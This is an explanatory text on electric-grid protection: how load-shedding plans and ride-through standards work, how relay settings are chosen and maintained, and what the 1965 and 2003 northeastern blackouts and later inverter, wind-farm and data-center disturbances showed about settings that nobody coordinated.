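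The same 25 percent shortage can make frequency fall at very different rates, depending on how much energy is stored in spinning machines. In an island with 10,000 MW of demand, the shortage is 2,500 MW. By the formula for the rate of fall, frequency would drop by about 1.9 Hz per second with 40 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, and by 6 Hz per second with 12.5 gigawatt-seconds. A plan that worked when most power stations had heavy rotors could therefore fail after solar plants and batteries replaced them, even if nobody changed a relay.

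The simulation must also include generators set to disconnect earlier than the standard's modeling curve assumes. Otherwise the plan might cut 500 MW of load while 600 MW of generation disconnected at the same frequency. The simulation must check for excessive voltage too, since shedding load leaves lines lightly loaded. If the plan requires it, transmission owners must provide automatic switching of lines, capacitors and reactors to keep the voltage down.

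### Choosing which customers lose power

The engineering calculation determines how many megawatts to cut, but not which customers to disconnect. Disconnecting a factory that uses 50 MW has much the same effect on the frequency as disconnecting 30,000 homes that together use 50 MW. Location matters for voltage and line flows, but many combinations of customers would usually still work.

Choosing among them requires a value judgement. Cutting off the factory affects fewer people directly, but may stop production for days. Cutting off homes may cost less money, but some residents depend on electric medical equipment. Most plans try to spare hospitals. Because a relay usually disconnects a whole circuit, homes and shops that happen to share a hospital's circuit also keep their supply, while similar homes a few streets away lose theirs.

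Automatic shedding is harder to make fair than manual cuts. Control-room operators can try to rotate an outage among neighborhoods, but a relay disconnects whichever circuit it is on. Unless the company moves the relays or changes which ones are active, the same customers lose power first each time. The company also has to know what each circuit supplies so that it doesn't cut off gas sites, as happened in Texas. A circuit with many rooftop solar panels can send power to the grid at midday, and disconnecting it then would make the shortage worse.

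In North America, the planning coordinator decides how much load each stage must cut and at what frequency. Transmission owners and distribution companies provide the relays and generally pick the circuits, within any limits that state or provincial authorities set. The 15 requirements of the standard, PRC-006-5, contain no rule about which customers to cut or spare. The planning coordinator must reply to written comments from these companies before finalizing the plan, but the standard does not require it to reply to comments from customers.

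It would be reasonable to treat the choice of which customers lose power first as a public decision. An engineer can show that two lists of circuits protect the grid equally well, but is no better placed than anyone else to decide whether a factory or a neighborhood should lose power first. There is a case for letting the companies write the detailed lists and keep them private, since they know the circuits and publishing the lists could help an attacker. A regulator could still set the priorities in public and check that the companies follow them.

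### Ride-through curves

Ride-through settings determine when equipment must stay connected rather than trip. A fault briefly lowers the voltage over a wide area, and if many generators disconnected at once, the grid could lose far more power than it would from the fault alone. A ride-through curve plots voltage or frequency against time. The plant must stay connected while conditions are inside the curve, but the owner may let it trip once they move outside.

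Since 1 October 2026, two North American standards have divided this work by type of equipment. PRC-024-4 covers conventional generators and some older types of wind turbine. PRC-029-1, NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources*, covers solar plants, batteries and modern wind plants. FERC approved both in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025). The voltage limits in PRC-029-1 are as follows.

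| Voltage at the grid connection (percent of normal) | Solar plants and batteries must stay connected for | Modern wind plants must stay connected for |
|---|---|---|
| Above 120 | No minimum | No minimum |
| Above 110, up to 120 | 1 second | 1 second |
| Above 105, up to 110 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90 to 105 | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| 70 to just under 90 | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 50 to just under 70 | 3 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
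| 25 to just under 50 | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Below 25 | 0.32 second | 0.16 second |

These times depend on how quickly line relays work. A zone 1 relay and its breaker usually clear a fault within 0.1 second, so a nearby solar plant must stay connected even if its voltage drops almost to zero. But if the first relay fails and a zone 2 relay clears the fault after 0.4 second, the plant may already have disconnected without breaking the rule. The grid would then lose the plant as well as the line. So anyone who lengthens the zone 2 delay to make the line relay more secure has to consider nearby generators.

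For frequency, PRC-029-1 requires plants to stay connected indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for about five minutes between 57 and 58.8 Hz or between 61.2 and 61.8 Hz. This requirement applies only while the frequency changes by 5 Hz per second or less. In the load-shedding example with frequency falling by 6 Hz per second, solar plants could lawfully disconnect just as the relays were cutting load to make up for a shortage.

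Requirements for conventional generators vary by region. At 59.4 Hz, a generator's protection must let it stay connected for at least 3 minutes on the western grid, 9 in Texas, 11 in Québec and about 20 on the eastern grid. The differences come from how much risk to the machine each region accepts to keep the grid supplied, not from how sturdy the turbines are. PRC-024-4 also states that the area outside the curve "is not a 'Must Trip Zone'", so an owner whose equipment can tolerate more may keep it connected longer.

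PRC-024-4 and PRC-029-1 also differ in what they regulate. PRC-024-4 mainly covers the settings of a generator's frequency and voltage protection. It exempts protection on auxiliary equipment such as pumps and fans, so a generator could comply and still stop because a pump stopped. PRC-029-1 covers how the whole plant performs. After a voltage dip, for example, the plant must normally restore its earlier power output within one second. Owners must show that the design meets the standard and keep recordings of real disturbances to show that the plant did what they expected.

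Older equipment cannot always comply. PRC-029-1 allows exemptions for plants already in service, but only if the owner can show that complying would require replacing hardware. Problems that new software or different settings could fix don't qualify. According to Ianni's *Protection System Settings*, Texas's own ride-through rule generally requires plants to tolerate a wider range of conditions but allows exemptions for software limitations as well as hardware ones.

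### The life of a setting

Protection engineers do a study before choosing a setting. Before shortening zone 3 on the example line from 120 to 98 ohms, an engineer would use a computer model of the grid to calculate fault currents with different lines and generators out of service. The engineer would then check that the relay detects the faults it should, does not trip under the required load, and operates in the right order with nearby relays.

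A second engineer should check the result without simply repeating the first one's assumptions. Many errors are simple, such as using the wrong scaling ratio. The 98 ohms apply to the line itself, but the relay receives scaled-down voltage and current. If the voltage is 3,000 times smaller and the current 600 times smaller, the engineer has to multiply by 600/3,000 and enter 19.7 ohms. Someone who thought the current was only 400 times smaller would enter 13.1. The relay would then reach just 66 ohms along the line, barely past the far end, even though the original study was correct.

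If another company owns the far end of the line or the next substation, the two companies have to compare settings. NERC's protection coordination standard, PRC-027, requires owners to review new settings and to send proposed ones to the neighboring owner where their equipment meets. Load-shedding plans need similar coordination when an island could include several planning areas. PRC-006-5 lets the planning coordinators adopt a common plan, study their plans together, or study them separately and report any changes needed.

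Before the relay goes into service, technicians carry out a commissioning test. They feed the relay artificial voltages and currents that imitate faults and heavy loads, and check that it trips at the intended values and that the breaker opens. The test can reveal a faulty wire or a mistyped number, but it cannot show that the study considered the right conditions, because the intended values come from that study.

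Later changes need the same care. The company should record who changed a setting, why, and who approved it, so that its records match the relay's actual settings. For generators, PRC-024-4 requires owners to give their frequency and voltage protection settings to the grid planner within 60 days of a written request. They then have 60 days to report any change to those settings, unless the planner has told them not to. The planner's model can therefore be out of date for about two months without anyone breaking this rule. NERC's cyber security standard CIP-010 also covers configuration changes to important grid computers, and a new version, CIP-010-5, takes effect in July 2028.

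A setting can also become wrong when the grid changes around it. If the owner of the example line replaces its conductors and raises the rating from 2,000 to 2,500 A, the loadability limit falls from 56 to 45 ohms, and the relay's setting has to change too. A new power station nearby can alter the fault currents. For load shedding, PRC-006-5 requires planners to update their data every year and repeat the full study at least every five years. If the frequency in an island falls low enough to start load shedding, they must assess within a year how the plan worked. If they find deficiencies, they must study the design again within two years of the event.

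### Who enforces the rules

PRC-023-6, on loadability, and PRC-006-5, on load shedding, remain the current standards. FERC's *RD23-5 Supporting Statement* explains that in the United States, either NERC, under FERC's oversight, or FERC itself can enforce them. Canadian provinces have their own arrangements. In Ontario, PRC-023-6 became enforceable in April 2024, according to *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026) from IESO, the province's grid operator.

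Reviews have found a fair number of possible problems. ReliabilityFirst (2022), the regional entity for parts of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic, reported on its 2017 to 2021 reviews of compliance with an earlier version of the generator standard. Possible violations or open enforcement cases made up 14 percent of the 85 findings on frequency protection and 18 percent of the 87 on voltage protection. Some may have turned out to be minor, and the companies reviewed may not have been typical. Even so, owners could check these requirements on paper, without waiting for a disturbance.

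There are too few qualified manufacturers and vendors to change the settings at every solar, wind and battery plant in time for the new ride-through standard, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026). NERC therefore told its enforcement staff how they could use discretion with owners who missed the deadlines for the design requirements, which were 1 October 2026 for plants on the main transmission system and 1 January 2027 for other plants that the standard covers. Until the settings are changed, some plants may still disconnect during disturbances that the standard requires them to ride through.

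Large electricity users can cause a similar problem, since a data center that disconnects during a voltage dip leaves the grid with too much generation. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) reported that NERC had issued a high-level alert about large computing loads. NERC is also drafting standards for them. One draft, CLO-003-1, covers how these loads' protection should coordinate with the grid's and what they must record during a disturbance. NERC took comments on it until 18 September 2026.

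## What did the blackouts of 1965 and 2003 show about people and automatic protection?

In 1965 and again in 2003, relays in northeastern North America disconnected lines that had no fault, and tens of millions of people lost power. The relays acted as engineers had set them to. The disconnections started the 1965 blackout and greatly sped up the 2003 blackout, which had other causes. Both times, people also had minutes or hours in which they might have prevented the worst of it but didn't.

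### 1965: a setting that demand outgrew

On 9 November 1965, the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, was sending power north to the Toronto area over five 230 kV lines. At 17:16:11 a backup relay disconnected one of them. Its power moved to the other four, pushing them above the level at which their own relays were set to act. Those relays disconnected them 0.9, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.7 seconds after the first.

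The setting dated from January 1963, and Ontario Hydro, the plant's owner, had a good reason for it. In 1956, a circuit breaker failed to open during a fault on one of the lines, according to the Federal Power Commission (1965), which investigated the 1965 blackout for the US president. Beck lost all its generation, and parts of Ontario and New York lost power. Ontario Hydro later changed its backup relays to disconnect a line if its main relay failed, if its breaker at Beck failed, or if a breaker stuck at Burlington, further along the line. The relays needed a sensitive setting to detect faults that far away. The engineers chose about 375 MW, although each line could carry considerably more. They faced the same conflict between dependability and security that zone 3 creates on a distance relay.

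In 1963 the lines carried much less than the relay setting of 375 MW. By November 1965 the winter peak was approaching, and emergency outages at a new steam plant had left Ontario short of reserves, so it was importing more power from the United States. The line that tripped first was carrying 356 MW on average, about 5 percent below the setting, and a normal fluctuation raised the flow enough to trip it. Ontario Hydro's control-room operators did not know that the relay would act at 375 MW.

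The lines were carrying far less power than the wires could handle, but almost as much as the relay settings allowed. Roughly 1,500 MW was flowing north from Niagara, or 375 MW per line if four lines shared it equally. Losing any one line could therefore trip the rest, so the grid was no longer N-1 secure even though no equipment had failed.

With the path to Toronto cut off, the 1,500 MW reversed and flowed into New York State, where the lines could not carry it. Within four seconds the grid had split into several parts. One part kept its power because its designers had planned for losing its connections. When the St. Lawrence plant near Massena, New York, lost its lines to the rest of the state, an automatic scheme, which engineers would now call a remedial action scheme, tripped five of its 16 generators. The others kept supplying nearby factories and the city of Plattsburgh. Beck had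 no similar scheme because nobody had expected to lose all five of its northern lines at once.

The decisive choice on 9 November was therefore nearly three years old. Engineers had made it to prevent a repeat of 1956, and it suited the power flows of 1963, but apparently nobody checked it against those of 1965. The Federal Power Commission could only advise companies to check the settings of important relays immediately and then review them frequently "in the light of changing circumstances", because it had no specific responsibility for the reliability of the grid.

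### Twelve minutes in New York City

The setting explains how the blackout started but not why it reached 30 million people. New York City still had power after the grid split, but it remained connected to New England and to a part of upstate New York that was about 1,100 MW short.

Consolidated Edison, the city's utility, had about 1,100 MW of reserve in its 47 running steam units. But steam plants take time to raise their output, and about a third of the reserve was in one large unit, which added only about 80 MW in four or five minutes. Frequency kept falling, which slowed the pumps and other equipment that the steam plants needed. The plants shut down one after another, and the city was dark by 17:28.

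The control-room operator had full authority to cut off some customers or to disconnect the city from its neighbors, but no instruction specified the grid frequency at which to do either. Under the industry's general guide, operators were to keep neighboring grids connected if at all possible, but they could open an overloaded connection. The Federal Power Commission wrote that the operator "did not make an immediate clear-cut decision". He eventually tried to cut the connection to the north, possibly after the city's grid had gone dead. The Commission thought that promptly cutting off customers in some parts of the city would probably have kept the power on in the rest.

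The Texas operators in 2021 had slightly less time, but because they had written thresholds, they did not have to work out whether to act. After 1965 the northeastern utilities adopted automatic load shedding and criteria for shedding load by hand within ten minutes. The blackout also led to the founding of NERC in 1968.

### 2003: the time people had

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in the Cleveland-Akron area of Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force and NERC (2004) reconstructed the events from recorders, control-room transcripts and computer models. For most of the afternoon, the problems developed slowly enough for people to deal with them.

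| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A generating unit at the Eastlake power station trips |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin 345 kV line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper 345 kV line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:39 to 15:59 | Twelve 138 kV lines trip, most of them after power from the larger lines has moved onto them |
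| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton 345 kV line, which has already tripped twice because of trees, trips again and stays out |
| 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells his manager that FirstEnergy seems to be losing its grid |
| 16:05:57 | A relay disconnects the Sammis–Star 345 kV line |

FirstEnergy had no system for detecting alarm failures. Its computer staff noticed a server failure at 14:54 and restarted the servers, but they didn't test the alarms or tell the control-room operators. According to NERC, more than 90 minutes passed before the operators suspected a problem with the alarms. On a normal day they would have received scores of routine alarms in that time.

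Other people tried to warn FirstEnergy's operators. American Electric Power, a neighboring utility, called at 14:32 and 15:19 about trips on the Star–South Canton line, but the operators had received no alarm and saw no problem. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times. In the last call, at 15:46, he said his unit was close to tripping and warned, "you're going to have a bigger problem". A tree-trimming crew was working three spans away when the Hanna–Juniper line touched a tree. The crew reported the fault but named the wrong line, which the operators could see was still carrying power. At 15:56 the operators still thought the main trouble was on someone else's grid.

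So the operators lost most of their time noticing and understanding the problem, the first two steps of the human decision cycle. The Task Force found that they rarely shared important clues with each other. They kept separate handwritten logs, one operator worked across the hall from the others, and the room had no wall map showing which lines were out of service.

The N-1 rule did not protect them either. After the 15:05 trip, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to reduce the load on its other lines, but the next 345 kV line tripped after 27 minutes. Half an hour is reasonable when failures are independent, because a second one is unlikely to come so soon. But these failures had a common cause, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to all three of the 345 kV lines that failed. NERC considered it extremely unlikely that the three would otherwise have failed within such a short time.

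By about 16:00, the remaining option was to shed load. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have lowered the current on the Sammis–Star line from 120 to 101 percent of its rating and raised the voltage at the Star end from 90.8 to 95.9 percent of normal. It concluded that shedding this load, either manually or by relay, could have averted the blackout.

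It is less clear that FirstEnergy could have done it. The company had no automatic scheme for shedding load when voltage was low, and it could disconnect few customers by remote control. Its emergency plan was mainly for shortages of generation and relied on sending staff out to rotate the cuts. It had given its operators no simulator training. When the shift supervisor recognized the danger, the operators had 20 minutes left. The load they would have had to cut was growing with every line that failed, and by 15:46 it may already have been too late.

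### 2003: the automatic part

At 16:05:55 an overloaded 138 kV line sagged into a tree, and much of its power moved to Sammis–Star. Two seconds later a zone 3 relay responded to the overload on Sammis–Star as if it were a distant fault and disconnected the line. Relays at Beck had already disconnected five lines in 1965 when there was no fault, although *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20*, an article on the Electricity Forum website, described the 2003 failure as a previously unknown way for a local failure to spread.

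| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star trips, cutting the 345 kV route into northern Ohio from the southeast |
| 16:08:59 to 16:09:06 | Two more 345 kV lines trip in Ohio, cutting the routes from the south and west |
| 16:10:36 to 16:10:38 | Lines trip across Michigan, separating Detroit from the west of the state |
| 16:10:38.6 | The last 345 kV line between Cleveland and Pennsylvania trips, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan soon jumps to 3,700 MW |
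| 16:10:40 | The flow reverses, with 2,100 MW going from Michigan to Ontario |
| 16:10:45 | The northeastern United States and most of Ontario separate from the rest of the eastern grid |
| About 16:13 | The cascade is over, and more than 508 generating units have shut down |

The cascade was slow for about three minutes after the Sammis–Star line tripped, and the grid settled into a new balance each time it lost a line. Then the long routes around Lake Erie began to fail, and large surges of power moved back and forth between regions. By 16:10:38.6, 29 generators had tripped. Another 50 tripped in the next 6.6 seconds, and 431 more tripped after the grid had broken into islands.

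Some automatic devices responded to events they were not designed for. A scheme in New Brunswick, in eastern Canada, was meant to trip generators if the province lost its main line to New England. The line stayed in service, but the power surge and the rise in frequency triggered the scheme, which tripped 380 MW of generation.

### Why load shedding did not save Cleveland

Between 16:10:39 and 16:10:50, automatic load shedding disconnected about 1,750 MW of load in the Cleveland area, but the area still blacked out. Shedding 1,500 MW five minutes earlier might have prevented the entire blackout.

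The relays had acted on frequency, which gave no warning of this emergency. While Cleveland was still connected to the eastern grid, its frequency stayed close to 60 Hz even though its lines were overloaded and its voltage was falling. Frequency dropped sharply only after the connecting lines had tripped.

Relays that shed load when voltage falls could have acted earlier. The Task Force says typical schemes start at 89 to 92 percent of normal voltage, or somewhat higher, after a delay of several seconds. These schemes were optional, and FirstEnergy had none. The Task Force's modeling suggested that such a scheme in northeastern Ohio might have acted by 16:09:06 and cut enough load to reduce or remove the overloads that followed.

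That is hard to reconcile with the same report's statement that, after 16:05:57, the line relays acted too fast for operators or automatic devices to intervene successfully. NERC wrote more cautiously that the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop with the protection and controls then installed. If that is what the report meant, its two statements are compatible, because FirstEnergy had not installed the voltage relays.

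After Cleveland was cut off, underfrequency relays tripped five power stations near the city, including the Perry nuclear plant. Their combined output was about 2,450 MW, so the area lost more generation than the 1,750 MW of load it shed. The load shedding also helped less than that total suggests. NERC found that relays disconnected about 1,300 MW first, and that another 434 MW went off only after the isolated area's remaining generators had tripped.

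The Task Force found that many generators in the blackout area had settings that did not fit with the local load-shedding plan, which made the plan less effective. Some also tripped in conditions that did not justify it. The plan might have failed even with better coordination, because power was swinging so violently between regions that a perfect match between generation and load would probably not have lasted.

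Load shedding helped in places that kept enough generation. New England cut about 1,100 MW of load, and most of the region kept power, as did the neighboring Canadian provinces on the Atlantic coast. New York cut more than 10,600 MW, and about half the load in western New York stayed on, but New York City lost power.

### Did the relays use up people's time?

Sammis–Star was the first line to trip in this way. In the next five minutes, another 13 important lines in Ohio and Michigan tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to do the same job. Some of the zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than 200 percent beyond their own lines and had no intentional delay.

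According to the Task Force, if these relays had not acted, each heavily overloaded line would have stayed in service while its wires heated and sagged, perhaps for 20 to 30 minutes, before touching something and causing a real fault. The grid could have adjusted after each loss, as it had earlier that afternoon. If this slower decline had lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, people might have recognized the problem and shed load, or an automatic voltage scheme might have done so.

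The investigators nevertheless did not count the relays as a cause of the blackout. NERC called conditions causes only if each was necessary for the blackout and together they were sufficient to produce it. It looked for causes before 16:05:57, because it judged that the cascade was practically unstoppable after that. These causes included FirstEnergy's failed alarms and neglected trees, and the weak support it received from the regional reliability coordinators. NERC listed the zone 3 relays among other deficiencies that needed further study.

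This classification depends partly on the boundary the investigators chose. Sammis–Star tripped on a zone 3 relay, at the moment NERC treated as the point of no return. The best defense of NERC's view is that the line was badly overloaded and would probably have failed soon anyway, so the relay determined when it failed but perhaps not whether it did. NERC also insisted that the true causes were people's decisions, not events such as a tree touching a line. But a relay setting is also a decision, and engineers in many regions had already stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kV and above.

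The Task Force called it "certain" that the relays had greatly expanded and accelerated the 2003 cascade, and the evidence is strong. Recorders logged the trips, and the investigators' model closely matched the measured flows and voltages until 16:10:40.

The estimate of how much time people would have gained is much less certain. The Task Force gave one example of a line surviving a severe overload, a 138 kV line that had lasted 20 minutes. It acknowledged that even sophisticated modeling could not predict the delay for the other lines, because the delay would depend on wind, loading, and the length, tension and ground clearance of every span.

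It is even more doubtful that people would have used the time well. FirstEnergy's operators had not used the previous hour, and they had no quick way to cut 1,500 MW. American Electric Power and PJM, the reliability coordinator to the east, understood by about 15:50 that there was an emergency, but they found no practical way to relieve the overloads across company boundaries. Even with another half hour, people would have needed a plan and the means to carry it out.

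Even with these doubts, the case shows that automation can take away time that people would otherwise have had. The zone 3 relays in Ohio acted within a second or two, so only other automatic devices could respond to a problem that control-room operators might have handled. NERC's later rule on relay loadability aims to leave such overloads to operators.

Some of the relays needed to act quickly. At 16:10:39, relays with no time delay disconnected two long lines between Pennsylvania and New York as the power surge reached them. This helped to shield the grid to the south, most of which kept its supply. The surge had grown and reversed within about two seconds, too fast for any control-room operator to have separated the two regions.

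## What happens when the grid operator does not know the settings?

Ontario Hydro owned the relays that started the 1965 blackout, but its control-room operators did not know the relays would act at 375 MW. Today the settings that matter may belong to hundreds of other companies. Wind farms, solar plants, trains and data centers all contain devices that can disconnect them from the grid in a fraction of a second. The N-1 rule works only if the grid operator can predict how much it will lose when one element fails. In the four cases below, faults caused much larger losses than the operator had planned for. All the devices followed written settings or conventional control software, not a learned model.

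### California, 2016: inverters that misread the frequency

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire broke out in the Cajon Pass in Southern California, near three 500 kV lines and two 287 kV lines, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2017). The fire caused faults on the lines, and solar plants producing about 1,200 MW stopped supplying power, although the faults had not disconnected them from the grid.

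The official investigation, NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), traced the loss to the inverters' settings. ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* explains that some inverters stopped because of false, nearly instantaneous frequency readings. Others would stop whenever the voltage left the range of 90 to 110 percent of normal.

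A simple calculation reproduces the frequency error. An inverter might estimate frequency by timing a single cycle of voltage, which lasts 16.67 milliseconds at 60 Hz. If a fault suddenly shifts the voltage wave so that it arrives 20 degrees late, that cycle seems to last 17.59 milliseconds, and the inverter calculates a frequency of 56.8 Hz while every generator is still turning at normal speed. If the inverter is set to shut down below 57 Hz with no delay, it does so. Timing six cycles would give about 59.4 Hz, and the inverter would keep running. Engineers who design load shedding already use a short delay to allow for this kind of error.

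The voltage setting protected the inverter at the grid's expense, because one fault could make every nearby plant with that setting stop together.

The Washington Examiner's *Grid watchdog raises alarm over solar panel problems* reported NERC's conclusion that the inverters were "susceptible to erroneous tripping". Manufacturers recommended changes, and NERC sent the industry an alert. But on 9 October 2017 another fire in Southern California led to a similar loss, which NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes. The problem persisted in 2024. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, a report by WECC, the regional entity for the western grid, covers four disturbances between March and June of that year. In the largest, the grid lost 1,046 MW of solar and wind power from 28 units. Relays had correctly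 cleared the original fault in all four disturbances.

Mandatory rules came about ten years after the fire. FERC issued its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) in February 2026, and the new ride-through standard for inverter-based plants took effect that October.

### Great Britain, 2019: two power stations and a fleet of trains

At 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Relays cleared the fault in less than 0.1 second, and the line was back in service after about 20 seconds. Small generators with a total output of about 500 MW disconnected. National Grid ESO (2020), then the grid operator, described this loss as normal for such a strike. Some of the generators' relays wrongly register a sudden shift in the voltage wave as a separation from the main grid.

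The other losses were abnormal. Within seconds, the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 MW and the Little Barford gas power station began to shut down, eventually losing 641 MW, according to *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, a summary of the official findings by the consultancy TNEI. National Grid ESO was holding 1,000 MW of automatic reserve, so these two losses exceeded it by 378 MW, before counting any small generators.

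The reserve stopped the fall in frequency at about 49.1 Hz. Then another turbine at Little Barford tripped, and just over a minute after the lightning the frequency reached 48.8 Hz, the threshold for the first stage of automatic load shedding. Relays cut off 1.1 million customers, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened on August 9th*. Frequency was back near 50 Hz within ten minutes of the first losses.

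Britain's Grid Code requires generators to ride through this kind of fault. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* points out that a single generator trips nearly every day. Operators hold reserve for the largest single loss because they assume that separate power stations fail independently. Hornsea and Little Barford had only the disturbance in common, but both failed to ride through it.

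Hornsea's failure came from how its control system behaved, not from a wrong threshold. Ørsted, the wind farm's owner, explained in National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) that the control system responded to a small voltage disturbance with growing swings, until the turbines' own protection disconnected them. Ørsted updated the software the next day. Nobody had predicted the swings before the control system entered service, so the grid operator could not have learned of them by asking for a list of settings.

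The trains caused most of the public disruption. Some commuter trains around London shut down when the supply frequency fell below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart some of them, but those with a newer version of the software stayed locked until a technician came out to each one. The delays lasted into Sunday 11 August, according to E3C's *GB Power System* (2019), the interim report of the government's energy emergencies committee. Automatic load shedding starts at 48.8 Hz, so any fall in frequency deep enough to trigger it would stop these trains first. A grid study would not normally include a train's software, but the grid operator's emergency plan depended on customers' equipment coping with frequencies that low.

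### South Australia, 2016: a limit on voltage dips

On 28 September 2016 tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 km/h struck South Australia. Two of them damaged three 275 kV lines at almost the same time, about 170 km apart, according to a summary of the official findings given to the Parliament of South Australia (2017). The resulting faults caused six voltage dips in two minutes. The wind farms rode through the first few dips as they should.

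But many of their turbines also counted the dips. The control settings allowed a fixed number of ride-throughs within two minutes, after which the turbine cut its output. A limit of this kind spares the turbine repeated stress, and few disturbances would ever reach it. AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report of the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the grid there, gives the sequence:

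1. Nine wind farms cut their output by a total of 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Eight did so because they had reached the limit on dips.
2. Power from the neighboring state of Victoria replaced it, raising the flow on the Heywood interconnector, the main link between the states.
3. About 0.7 second after the last wind farm's reduction, protection against loss of synchronism disconnected the interconnector.
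4. The state lost all supply at 4:18 p.m.

The interconnector had been importing about 900 MW, according to a ministerial statement to the Parliament of South Australia (2016). With few heavy rotors turning, the state was then like the small island in the earlier calculation, and its frequency fell too fast for automatic load shedding to act in time.

The turbine makers and wind farm owners had information about the limit that AEMO lacked. AEMO's models of the wind farms left the limit out, so its simulations would have shown the farms riding through every dip. According to InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017), AEMO found that changes in the wind were not a material factor in the blackout, although public argument afterward had centered on them.

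AEMO's modeling indicated that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had not cut their output. According to a report republished by Shine, AEMO could not rule out a later blackout but knew of no damage that would have caused one. The owners changed the settings soon afterwards so that the turbines could ride through more dips. This only required entering a different number in the control software, which the owners could have done years earlier if AEMO had known to ask.

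### Virginia, 2024: data centers that counted to three

Eight years later, the same type of setting appeared on the customer side of the meter. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. The line's automatic controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end. The fault was permanent, so each attempt lowered the voltage again. The first attempts from the two ends coincided and caused a single dip. NERC's *Incident Review* gives the times.

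| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | Arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A reconnects |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B reconnects |

During the dips the voltage was 25 to 40 percent of normal, and relays cleared every fault correctly. Even so, about 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, all of it from data centers. The data centers' own controls had moved them to backup power, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of the demand.

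A data center normally has batteries that take over at once when the voltage dips and return the load to the grid when it recovers. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff usually have to switch these back by hand. Many sites also have a counting rule, typically three dips within one minute, after which the site stays on backup until somebody reconnects it manually. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation by Bauer (2025), called this "3 strikes you're out". In one disturbance, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

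Changing one setting on either side could have prevented most of the loss. If the line's controls had waited more than a minute between one pair of reconnection attempts and the next, no one-minute period would have contained three dips. The data centers would also have stayed connected if they had been set to disconnect after five dips in a minute instead of three. The utility's engineers chose the reconnection times and the data center companies chose the count, apparently without either group considering the other's choice.

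The grid was in little danger. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107 percent of normal, and control-room operators brought it down by switching off capacitors. NERC was concerned that operators had not expected the loss and that data centers were growing quickly.

Another loss of about 1,500 MW followed in the same area on 17 February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. That morning a mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia, and relays correctly disconnected the line. According to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, data centers using 2,970 MW then moved to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which led a second group using 1,099 MW to leave the grid too, in a small cascade of customers rather than lines. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Control-room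 operators lowered generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, but they could do nothing about the disconnections.

Engineers disagree about what was wrong with the settings. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centers at Amazon Web Services, argued in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. An early transfer makes sense for one building, because moving to a battery costs almost nothing and losing its computers can cost a great deal. In his account, the trouble came when companies copied the same design across a region and nobody coordinated it with the grid. Savalia seems right about the cause, but his account also supports Bernabeu's conclusion, because a setting shared by thousands of machines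 has to be judged partly by its effect on the grid.

### New rules for large computing loads

In January 2025, when NERC published its review of the Virginia event, data centers did not have to register with NERC and were not subject to its standards. In the review, NERC asked whether that should change. Over the next two years, NERC, FERC and the grid operators moved from advice towards binding rules.

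| Date | Step | Does it bind data centers? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2026 | NERC alert to utilities and grid operators | No |
| 16 July 2026 | FERC orders NERC to write standards | Not directly |
| 1 August 2026 | Ride-through rule takes effect in Texas | Yes, in Texas |
| October 2026 | NERC's first three standards pass their final ballot | Not until FERC approves them |
| 16 November 2026 | PJM files a ride-through rule with FERC | From 16 January 2027, if FERC approves |

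NERC issued the May alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after responses to an earlier alert showed that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. NERC asked grid planners to collect the settings of data centers' backup systems, including when and at what voltage a site would return to the grid. It also asked transmission owners to install fault recorders and, where possible, to test each site by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 percent while the computers were running. Companies had to report to NERC by 3 August on what they had done, but they faced no penalty if they had not taken these steps.

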